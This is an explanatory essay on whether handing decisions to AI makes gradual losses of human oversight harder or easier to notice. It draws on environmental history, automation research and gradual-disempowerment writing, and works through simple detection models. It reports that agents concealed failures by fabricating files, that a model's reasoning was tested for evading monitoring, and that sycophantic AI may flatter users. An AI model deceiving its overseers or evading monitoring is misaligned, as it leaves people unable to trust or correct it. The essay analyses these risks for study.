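# Would delegating decisions to AI intensify or counteract creeping normality?

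## What creeping normality is and how delegation to AI could affect it

Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change that happens in many small steps, when people would have resisted the same change had it come at once. The idea grew out of writing about environmental decline. A forest or a fish stock can shrink over several lifetimes without alarming anyone in any single year. A popular image for this is a frog that sits still in slowly heated water, though real frogs don't behave this way. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because people now hand it decisions they used to make themselves, often a little at a time. This could make gradual losses harder to notice because fewer people would be looking, but it could also make them easier to notice because software can compare the present with measurements from years ago every day.

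### Diamond's account and two neighbouring ideas

The standard example is Easter Island, which had no trees over ten feet tall when Europeans first landed there in 1722. In *Easter's End*, Jared Diamond (1995) asked why the islanders had not stopped before they cut down the last palm. He reported that pollen from sediment cores shows the clearing well under way by the year 800 and the palm extinct not long after 1400, so the loss took about six centuries. He argued that nobody ever faced such a stark choice. In any given year, people cleared one patch of woodland while trees grew back on an abandoned garden somewhere else. Only old people who remembered their childhoods could have seen a difference, and their children could not have made sense of what they described. By the time the last fruit-bearing palm fell, palms had long since stopped mattering to the economy. Critics dispute this history,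 as Discover's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* recounts, but the reasoning about perception can be judged separately.

The 1995 article describes the idea without naming it. Diamond later names it in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, where he credits politicians with the phrase "creeping normalcy" and uses it for slow trends obscured by noisy fluctuations. In his account, each year's change is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs. In a warming climate, for example, one summer may still be several degrees cooler than the last. Meanwhile, people's standard for what is normal gradually shifts with the trend, so each year they compare the present with something already degraded. Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse* includes this in a longer list of failures. Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), an outline of the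 relevant chapter, lists slow, noisy trends as one reason societies fail to perceive a problem, along with causes that nobody can see and managers who live far away.

Shifting baseline syndrome is closely related to creeping normality. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it, also in 1995, in researchers who took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state of the sea. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, define it as a decline in people's accepted norms for environmental conditions. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes two forms. In generational amnesia, younger or newer people do not know past conditions because nobody passed the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget the earlier condition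 and believe that things were always as they are now. Institutions can also overlook past conditions, even when they have data. When a British conservation body set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, it used figures from the previous ten years and so left out two centuries of decline.

The syndrome concerns what people take as normal, while creeping normality also requires that they accept the result. Someone who remembers the old forest may still accept its loss because no single felled tree seemed worth fighting over. The syndrome doesn't require small steps, since children born after a sudden loss will also take the depleted state as normal.

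Normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, applies to organisations with explicit standards. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had shown damage after earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and followed it consistently, though she had expected to find managers who broke the rules. Engineers examined the damage and applied a fix, and with each safe return the problem looked more like an acceptable risk. An essay from the University of Chicago Press summarises the pattern as a slow reclassification of "not okay" into "okay". Before the final launch, engineers advised against flying below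 53°F, but managers overruled them and the shuttle flew at 36°F. This is a special case of creeping normality because people noticed the deviation each time and approved it.

### What people delegate, and why the question matters

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make, with or without later review. The mildest form is advice. A recruiter who sees a ranked list of applicants still makes the choice, but one who always takes the top name has in practice delegated it. In a stronger form, the system decides and a person checks some of the results. The strongest form uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions, such as running programs, sending messages or placing orders, and ask for approval at a few steps or at none. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) count product recommendation,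 trading and logistics among the areas where people have already delegated some choices, and expect more delegation in hiring, investment and the selection of suppliers. They also judged that individual humans still guided most economic activity.

AI can therefore be involved in creeping normality in two ways. Delegation may itself be the slow change that people fail to notice, as they review a smaller share of decisions each month. Or people may rely on an AI system to track some other slow change, in a fishery or a hospital's error rate, and the system may help or hinder them in noticing it.

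Kulveit and colleagues hypothesise that people could lose influence over their institutions through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it is why the question matters. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service, for example, has reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, these systems depend less on people, who then have less bargaining power to steer them. Losses of influence in one system then spread to others, as when firms that profit from automation use their money to shape policy and opinion. They argue that the process could end with people unable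 to command resources or influence outcomes, and that this loss would be effectively irreversible. Their argument is about incentives and does not measure how far any such process has gone.

### Failing to notice, accepting, and being unable to stop

Creeping normality occurs when people fail to notice a gradual loss, or notice it and accept it. Discussions of gradual loss often confuse these two cases with a third, in which people notice the loss but cannot stop it. Suppose the staff of an insurance office once read every claim decision, but now an AI system decides claims and they read 40% of the decisions. They may believe they still read nearly all of them, in which case the old figures would startle them. They may know the true share and regard it as normal, although they would have refused the same arrangement if a manager had proposed it all at once. Or they may know and object, but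 carry on because rival insurers have cut their costs in the same way. A better record of how many decisions staff read helps those who have not noticed the change and might prompt those who have accepted it to reconsider, but it does very little for those who already object and have no power to change it.

Diamond distinguishes failing to perceive a problem from perceiving it and not trying to solve it. He blames the second on clashes of interest, in which a few people gain a great deal and the losses are spread thinly over everyone else. Until 1971, no Montana law required mining companies to clean up after abandoning a mine, so they dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds. After the state passed such a law, companies took out the valuable ore and declared bankruptcy before they had to pay for the clean-up. Neither practice resulted from slow perception of the problem. His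 Easter Island story also involves a clash of interests, since he supposed that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs would have overridden any islander who raised the alarm.

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis rests only partly on creeping normality. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Most of their reply is about coordination. They argue that economic pressure would undermine the political and cultural means of resistance. They also suggest two reasons people might not notice: strong growth could mask a shift in economic power, and people find it hard to value their indispensability because they have never lived without it. Much of the hypothesis could therefore hold even if people noticed every step of delegation, and showing that they miss the steps would not be enough to establish it.

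Accepting a gradual change is not necessarily a mistake. The insurance staff might learn over a year that the system makes fewer errors than they do, and sensibly stop reading the routine claims. This would count as creeping normality only if they would have resisted the whole change at the outset, and even then that resistance may have been the mistake.

### A model with a fixed and a moving reference

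A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the standard of comparison affects whether observers react to a gradual change. People review 100% of decisions up to month 0, and the share then falls by 1 percentage point a month. Observers compare each month's share with a reference and react when the gap exceeds their alert threshold of 10 points.

A fixed reference is a past value that someone records once and does not update. Observers who compare each month with the original 100% see a gap of 10 points in month 10 and react in month 11, when the gap is 11 points and a person still reviews 89% of decisions.

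A moving reference is a standard that people update with recent experience, such as the mean of the previous *w* months. If the share falls steadily by *d* points a month, last month's value was *d* points above today's, the value two months ago was 2*d* points above, and so on back to *w* months ago, which was *wd* points above. The average of the numbers from 1 to *w* is (*w* + 1)/2, so the gap between the reference and the current value is *d*(*w* + 1)/2 points. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) gives the same (*w* + 1)/2 as the average age of the data in a moving average, which is also how far the average lags behind a trend. A mean of five values, for example, lags by three periods.

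With a twelve-month window and a fall of 1 point a month, the gap grows to 6.5 points by month 12 and stays there, and the observers never react. After five years, a person reviews 40% of decisions, the reference is 46.5%, and the month looks about as ordinary to the observers as earlier months did.

People do seem to judge some things this way. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore et al., 2019) found that people judge the weather against a baseline set by recent years. Kerlin (2019) gives the window as the past two to eight years. Against that baseline, projected temperatures stay close to normal throughout the 21st century despite large warming. Official analysis has the same weakness if the analyst picks a short window. *Decoding climate anomalies* shows that the 2003 heatwave looks unremarkable compared with the mean of the hot,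 dry years 2018 to 2022, but extreme compared with a 30-year reference.

The model's result is sensitive to its numbers, as a few variations show. All of them keep the threshold at 10 points.

| Reference | Fall per month | Gap once it settles | First reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100% | 1 point | keeps growing | month 11 |
| Mean of previous 12 months | 1 point | 6.5 points | never |
| Mean of previous 12 months | 2 points | 13 points | month 7 |
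| Mean of previous 24 months | 1 point | 12.5 points | month 14 |
| Mean of previous 24 months | 0.5 points | 6.25 points | never |

People can still notice some trends when their reference point moves. Observers with a two-year memory notice the original decline only three months later than observers with a perfect record, but they miss a decline half as fast. Faster change is easier to notice, which counts against the common assumption that speed always makes losses easier to miss. The weather figures may be a poor guide to how far back people look when they judge work they have delegated.

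In one variation of the model, observers keep a fixed reference but reset it to the current value each time they react, much as NASA did with its O-rings. They raise the alarm five times in five years, and the share still ends at 40%. In another, staff turnover produces generational amnesia. Someone who arrives in month 30 takes 70% as normal and does not react until month 41, when the share has dropped to 59%. If nobody stays longer than ten months, nobody reacts at all. The model does not cover whether the people who object can restore the old level of review.

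In these terms, delegating decisions to AI could change the speed of the fall, the reference, the alert threshold, or who is watching. The speed depends on how quickly people can hand over further decisions. The reference depends on whether anyone records an early value and leaves it unchanged. The threshold could rise through approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests, most of them harmless, pay less attention. The number of people watching may depend on friction, the effort, delay, disagreement or refusal that makes people attend to a decision. An office that removes the effort of deciding may also remove the only occasion on which anyone looked.

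## Arguments that delegation to AI would make gradual loss harder to notice

There are four arguments that delegation would make gradual losses harder to notice: AI could speed up change, hide the decisions behind it, remove the staff who would have objected, and wear out the people who remain to supervise. The sources for these arguments are mostly about the risk of people losing control, so only parts of them address whether people would notice the losses.

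### Speed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could create and test ideas, stories and political messages much faster than people can. Societies learn to resist harmful ideas through experience, as they slowly did with spam email and online radicalisation, and faster change would leave them less time to learn. Regulators could also fall behind. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that this acceleration can reinforce itself, because when some people use AI to write and decide faster, others face shorter deadlines and turn to AI to meet them.

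These are reasons to expect laws and habits to lag behind, but they don't show that people would fail to notice. People can see a change clearly and still have no law or custom for dealing with it. In the model with a twelve-month moving reference, observers notice faster change more easily. They miss a fall of 1 point a month but react to a fall of 2 points a month, because only the faster fall opens a gap above their alert threshold of 10 points.

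The argument works only if people also adapt faster. Suppose the pace of change doubles and the observers' memory shrinks from twelve months to six. The gap is then 2 × 7/2 = 7 points, so they stay silent, and the share reaches 40% in two and a half years instead of five. Observers react when the gap, *d*(*w* + 1)/2, exceeds 10 points, so at 2 points a month any memory of nine months or less keeps them silent. At 4 points a month, it would have to be four months or less.

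Memory may plausibly shrink like this because people remember a number of changes rather than a length of time. If they compare each new arrangement with the average of the last twelve, and each is 1 point worse than the one before, the gap is 6.5 points however quickly the changes come. Faster change would then be no easier to notice, but the loss would be complete much sooner. If people instead remember a fixed length of time, faster change produces a larger gap and is easier to notice. Only measurements of how quickly people adapt can settle which is closer to the truth. People have been found to judge the weather against the past two to eight years, but that finding doesn't show whether the window shrinks when change speeds up.

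AI's speed could also make losses harder to notice by causing more of them at the same time. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that can handle any single problem but not many at once, such as a company that can answer one freedom of information request but misses the legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. A regulator with enough staff to follow ten trends might miss a steep decline if it is one of two hundred. Their real example comes from academic publishing, where AI made it easy to mass-produce weak papers and moderators could not keep up. One large preprint archive now considers survey and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. The increase was hardly gradual, though, and the archive noticed it and responded.

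Very fast change may not be creeping normality. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for managing advanced AI as a matter of national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that automation used to arrive in increments but may now strike entire sectors at once. Workers who all lost their jobs in the same year would notice. The speed argument therefore applies only when change is fast enough that people lose track of how things used to be, but each step is still too small to alarm them.

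### Hidden decisions

When a government office changes how it treats applicants, the change usually leaves traces. Someone writes a memo, managers retrain the staff, officials argue about it, and a committee may hold a hearing. If an AI system handles the applications, its operator can make the same change by updating the model or rewriting the prompt (the system's written instructions), and applicants and most of the staff may see no sign of it.

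Kulveit and colleagues make a general version of this argument about states. The public can question human officials and hold them accountable, but AI decisions may be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and even attempting a review may require more AI. They also expect AI to help draft and interpret laws, which could leave citizens subject to rules they cannot understand without assistance. Those citizens would struggle to compare the current rules with those of ten years ago.

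Automation can also hide a slow trend when nobody has changed any rule. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants, points out that a control system can "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller that keeps the water level constant will open the inlet a little further each week, and the gauge will show the same level. Once the inlet is fully open, the level starts to drop, and by then the leak is large. Someone refilling the tank by hand would have noticed that it took more water every week. An AI system that corrects errors in a deteriorating database could hide the deterioration in the same way. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system also watch for unusual movements, which in the tank would include changes in the inlet's position.

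Records of an AI system's work can reveal a change that nobody announced, but they reveal abrupt changes much more easily than slow ones. Software can record far more than any office of clerks did, and an operator can store every prompt, model version and decision, along with the date of each change. Chin and colleagues describe a public complaint by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, about an update to Anthropic's model Claude in February 2026. She reported that her team put in the same effort as before, but the model used 80 times as many requests and 64 times as much output text to produce worse results. This change was abrupt, and her team could compare numbers from before and after the update.

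A log is of limited use if nobody can read it in time. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that a supervisor would have to follow the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses, the inputs it gives them and its exchanges with other components. Agents produce this material faster than people can review it, and some of it changes or disappears. A supervisor may not even be able to find out why an agent chose a particular tool. A summary would be quicker to read, but agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources, and they recommend that auditors check summaries against the raw record of what the agent did.

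In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting its architecture and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. This is a worry about creeping normality within AI development, although here people noticed an early step and objected in public.

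A complete log mostly helps someone who already suspects that something has changed. In creeping normality, nobody suspects anything, so nobody searches the log. Paper records had the same weakness. Bainbridge noted that plants often made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. To find a slow trend in a log, someone has to choose a few figures in advance and regularly compare them with old values. Delegation makes these comparisons less work, but it also makes it easier to assume that somebody else is doing them.

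### Lost friction

An official who dislikes a new policy can object, delay it, leak it to a newspaper or resign. Each of these slows the policy down and alerts other people to the change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states depend on people with this kind of discretion at every level, from clerks who interpret the rules to soldiers who can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. The researchers expect governments to find AI systems attractive partly because such systems, if successfully controlled, would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. If a government replaced its officials with these systems, the public would lose the warnings that officials' objections used to provide.

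The number of people doing the work matters as well as their independence. Suppose each of ten clerks has a 5% chance of publicly objecting to a worsening practice in any given month. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If an AI system takes over most of the work and two clerks remain, the chance drops to about 10%. This assumes that clerks decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, so the real difference could be smaller.

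AI companies may be under similar pressure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies research on industrial disasters to AI and argues that production pressure gives companies a reason to minimise how much safety processes slow their work. The burden of proof then shifts to the people who urge caution. That burden is especially heavy when change is gradual, because someone who wants to stop one small step has to show that that step alone is harmful, when most of the harm comes from many steps combined.

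Friction from human officials is often arbitrary, however. An official who delays a harmful rule may delay a useful one for the same reasons, or may be waiting for a bribe. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list less corruption as one of the attractions of AI administration. Objections can also be hard to interpret. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators ran the process by hand at night unless a manager was present. The managers could have taken this as a warning about the automation or as a sign that skilled workers were bored. Bainbridge used it to illustrate how much people value their skills.

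People also start to ignore warnings that come too often. Bainbridge observed that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and people soon stop listening to a colleague who objects to everything. Even specific, well-founded warnings can fail, as they did when NASA's managers overruled the engineers before the Challenger launch.

A more serious weakness of the friction argument is that the staff's sense of what is normal also shifts. A clerk who joined two years ago treats that year's rules as normal and objects only to steps that look wrong by comparison. Officials and soldiers are therefore more likely to refuse an abrupt and shocking order than to resist a slow drift. Long-serving staff are a partial exception because they may remember the original practice, provided they have not adjusted to each change. The friction argument is better at explaining who could stop an abuse than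 who would notice a gradual loss, although many gradual losses include a few abrupt steps that might provoke someone to object.

Organisations could also deliberately add checks that slow down the most important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and that agents obtain explicit verification before taking a consequential step. These checks would be less arbitrary than relying on whichever official happens to object, but they would also be easy to remove. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company would have a commercial reason to drop the checks one by one, and each removal could look harmless.

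### Worn-out overseers

The last argument concerns the people who supervise a machine after it has taken over the work. Bainbridge's irony of automation is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. A good system rarely fails, so the operator rarely practises taking over. When it does fail, something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

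Bainbridge described several ways in which automation weakens the operator. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation.

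Bainbridge cited laboratory studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. The automated plants of her time also relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and she reported a concern that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Once those supervisors retire, there may be nobody left who knows what competent manual control looked like, a loss that resembles generational amnesia.

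Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who must approve one action after another develop approval fatigue and fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent or has citations, or code because it passed its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and so lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Companies may also use approvals to train the next version of the system. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could reward the system for producing more of them, which would weaken scrutiny further.

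An overseer's decline can look like an improvement in the AI system. Suppose a system makes ten serious errors a month and its overseer catches eight. Two years later the overseer is out of practice and catches only four of the ten. The office's records now show half as many errors, just as they would if the system made only five and the overseer still caught 80% of them. Managers who saw these records might reasonably cut back on review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. If the overseer now finds only four of ten planted errors, the overseer has become less reliable, whether or not the system has improved.

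Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that AI capabilities are advancing too quickly for people to catch up, which is a forecast about both the technology and its users.

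A better reply is that organisations can prevent much of the decline. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose regular work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. The two papers differ on planting errors to keep operators alert. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failures artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling staff to expect a small number of test cases might avoid this. All of these measures take time, and they look unnecessary when the system works well. Yet Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

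### When the losses reinforce each other

Some writers combine these arguments into a chain in which each loss causes the next. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines institutions after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In this account, AI systems direct money and attention towards vivid crises. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside these systems, so institutions bypass it. People who no longer deliberate lose the expertise and standing they need to contest the next round of delegation. They keep their votes and formal authority but have little influence over what happens. Sahoo argues that this outcome "would be invisible because it would be gradual", and that officials would defend each step as a rational response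 to technical constraints.

In Sahoo's simulations, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if institutions adopt safeguards such as formal procedures for contesting decisions. These estimates depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how institutions behave, and no field data support them. As a remedy, Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency, including protected budgets for long-term prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster.

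Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar spiral but emphasize competition more. Companies first use AI for emails and administrative tasks, then for whole projects, departments and supply chains. The economy becomes so fast and complicated that only more AI can keep up with it. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too costly to consider. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Managers in this account know what they are delegating, but they accept each step because it seems sensible or because refusing would put them out of business. The spiral therefore continues more because people accept it or can't stop it than because they fail to notice it.

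The evidence for these chains is uneven, as the following table shows.

| Link | Who proposes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and cost lead organisations to delegate more | Hendrycks and colleagues, Sahoo | Arguments about incentives |
| People lose skills they no longer use | Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues | Data from several fields, including a study of endoscopists that Chin and colleagues cite |
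| Tired overseers approve things they have not examined | Mitchell and colleagues | Users' own reports and studies of overreliance |
| Training on those approvals weakens scrutiny further | Mitchell and colleagues | Argument only; they call the loop "potential" |
| People become unable to contest or reverse delegation | Sahoo, Hendrycks and colleagues | Simulation and argument |

The best-supported steps in these arguments are about individuals losing skill or attention, though some of the evidence is indirect. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with an AI model show reduced brain connectivity, but this doesn't measure how well people supervise AI agents. The steps from individual decline to a permanent loss for society have the least evidence.

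As Chin and colleagues recount, the payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Klarna could do this because there were still people to hire who knew how to do the work. Rehiring might be much harder in an industry where every company had made the same cuts for twenty years.

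## Arguments that AI could make gradual loss easier to notice

AI could help people notice a gradual loss by keeping a record of how things used to be, comparing the present with that record for years, and alerting someone when the difference becomes large. A careful person could do the same, but the work is dull and people eventually retire. Software could track thousands of quantities at once for very little money. Each of these three functions has different advocates, and each can fail while the others work.

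### Keeping a fixed record

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, already uses both a fixed and a moving reference. Meteorologists describe a place's usual weather with 30-year averages called "normals". Standard normals used to cover periods that did not overlap, such as 1931 to 1960 and 1961 to 1990, so the official figures could be decades out of date. In 2015, WMO redefined them to cover the most recent 30-year period whose final year ends in 0, which is currently 1991 to 2020.

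WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) says the agency wants the reference period updated every decade because old averages would mislead people who need to know today's climate, such as farmers choosing crops or energy companies forecasting peak demand. To track climate change, however, WMO still recommends comparing temperatures with the fixed period from 1961 to 1990. For the temperature targets in the Paris Agreement, it uses 1850–1900 as the baseline, and 2020 was about 1.2°C warmer than that period.

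Moving the reference period by even ten years makes a visible difference. *Change of reference period for climate data* gives the example of January 2021, which was 0.43°C warmer than the average for 1981 to 2010 but only 0.24°C warmer than the average for 1991 to 2020. The update removed more than two-fifths of the apparent warming. When Sweden's weather service was preparing to adopt the 1991–2020 averages, Nina Kirchner and Alasdair Skelton of Stockholm University warned that these new normals would make climate change harder to explain. The public would need reminding that the 1.5-degree goal refers to 1850–1900, not to any of the normals.

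An insurance office that delegates claims decisions to AI could copy this arrangement. It could use last year's figures to plan staffing, and keep the figures from before the AI system arrived to see how much decision-making has changed since. Storing both would cost almost nothing, but managers might consult only the recent figures because those are the ones they need day to day.

It is less clear what a record of human influence should contain. Kulveit and colleagues call for efforts to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise their research priorities as learning to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measuring which remedies work. These are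 research questions more than quantities that someone could start recording now. Meteorologists could measure temperature long before they needed a fixed reference, but there is no agreed unit of human influence.

### Watching long trends

Fujimoto and Benz warn that human control over military systems could decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded their authority. They suggest that methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over many years, might reveal the loss before its worst effects. They don't specify a method, but they expect this to become possible once researchers define disempowerment more clearly.

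One simple candidate is the cumulative sum, a standard tool for detecting slow drift in factory production. Suppose the insurance office creates an index of how many claim files its staff read each month and sets it to 100 when the AI system arrives. Every month, a program subtracts the index from 100, takes off another 2 points to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would drop below zero, the program sets it to zero so that a few good months cannot hide a later decline. The program sends an alert when the total exceeds 20.

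If the index falls by 1 point a month, the first two months add nothing to the total because the shortfall does not exceed the allowance. Month 3 adds 1 point, month 4 adds 2, and so on, so the total rises from 1 to 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. The alert comes in month 8, when the index is at 92. If the index falls by only 0.25 points a month, the total stays at zero until month 9, reaches 19.5 in month 20 and passes the limit in month 21. By then the index has fallen only 5.25 points.

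The cumulative sum can also use a moving reference, such as the average of the previous twelve months, instead of the fixed 100. The table below compares both versions with the earlier model's alert threshold of 10 points.

| Rule | Reference | Fall of 1 point a month | Fall of 0.25 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above 10 points | Fixed at 100 | month 11 | month 41 |
| Gap above 10 points | Mean of previous 12 months | never | never |
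| Cumulative sum | Fixed at 100 | month 8 | month 21 |
| Cumulative sum | Mean of previous 12 months | month 10 | never |

Adding up small gaps partly makes up for a moving reference. A fall of 1 point a month produces a 6.5-point gap, which is well above the allowance, so the total keeps growing. With the slower fall, the gap settles at about 1.6 points. The allowance cancels this gap every month, so the program never sends an alert.

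This example has no noise, which makes detection look easier than it is. Without noise, the office would not need a cumulative sum. It could react to any gap above 5 points and get its alerts in months 6 and 21. But real figures vary with holidays, illness and busy seasons. A single month at 90 would trigger the 5-point rule, but it would add only 8 to the cumulative sum, which would shrink by 2 a month once the index returned to 100.

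Noise also causes false alarms. Suppose staff are reading as many files as ever, but the index varies randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 4 points. By a common approximation, the cumulative sum then gives a false alarm about once every 78 years. If the standard deviation is 8 points, it gives one about every 27 months. Doubling the limit to 40 would reduce this to about one every 12 years, but real declines would take longer to detect. Even without noise, the two alerts would come in months 11 and 26 instead of 8 and 21.

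Monitoring many things at once increases the number of false alarms. A program that follows a thousand such indexes, each with a false alarm every 78 years, would produce about 13 false alarms a year. The low cost of monitoring is the main reason to expect AI to help, but an organisation that monitors everything still needs people to investigate the alerts.

### Alerting people who can act

*Design sketches* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes several hypothetical tools that could turn information of this kind into warnings: a forecasting system that people could consult as easily as a search engine, a program that simulates a policy's consequences hundreds of times, and a tool that gathers public information about what organisations are doing and why. *Design sketches* mentions gradual disempowerment as a danger that is very difficult to notice and stop without better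 awareness.

Forecasts are particularly relevant to creeping normality because they add up the small changes in advance. Staff may not care if they hear that they will read slightly fewer files next month. But if they hear that at this rate they will read only 40% of files in five years, they face something close to the single large change they would have resisted.

Forethought also proposes "guardian angels", programs that run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret. To help with gradual losses, such a program would have to consider how many steps have already been taken as well as the next one. For example, a manager will probably never regret skipping one review, so it would be more useful to warn the manager that this is the fortieth review skipped since January.

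Current AI models are comparable to strong human forecasters, according to Forethought, but their probabilities are not consistently reliable, and they often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data. Past frequencies often help least with the most important questions. Simulated scenarios are even harder to check, because a scenario set in 2030 can't be tested until then.

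Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, so most of the public would hear warnings second-hand. It also recognises that people could use these tools to scheme against others, or to outmanoeuvre anyone who can't afford the best version. It therefore favours wide access. If many people see the same analysis, it is harder for anyone to exploit what others don't know.

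The person who receives an alert also needs to be able to question it. Fujimoto and Benz retell the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer responsible for reporting missile attacks. In September 1983, the warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov distrusted it and, against procedure, declared a false alarm. It later turned out that the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Gradual losses allow more time for checking. An office that receives a false alert about its review figures can take a week to check them, so its monitor can be more sensitive than a missile warning system.

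### Honest AI advisers

Davidson (2025), responding to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people may not need specially designed alerts if AI systems become capable enough. Leaders could ask an AI adviser where their policies are heading, and an honest adviser would tell them. The argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them intend.

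A few countries and companies would control the leading AI systems, so the people making the important decisions might number only in the dozens. They would want truthful AI, which would tell them if they were about to lose power. Davidson thinks they could then agree to stop, because there would be few of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

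Davidson also treats gradual change as an advantage. People could study a slow loss of influence as it happened, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. Creeping normality is a reason to doubt this, because people who adapt to every step may never use the extra time. Slowness helps only if someone keeps comparing the present with a fixed baseline, which an honest AI adviser could do if it had access to the old figures.

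The argument works better for leaders than for everyone else. Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence while those who own capital or control AI systems keep theirs. A president's AI adviser might give the president plenty of warning and do nothing for the public. As a remedy, Davidson suggests that everyone have an AI that actively represents their political interests.

Davidson then tries to make the best case against this optimism. People may prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies sell it. These systems remain accurate on questions that users can check, which could make them look trustworthy on the rest. In this scenario, a few providers still offer truthful AI, but most people take its warnings as attacks on their status. Developers eventually stop supporting truthful answers on topics that embarrass them. They may delude themselves about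 this, leaving even their own staff without truthful AI advice. Davidson finds this story more convincing than expected but still does not consider it a major threat, because developers need AI to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions. Their employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful models for themselves.

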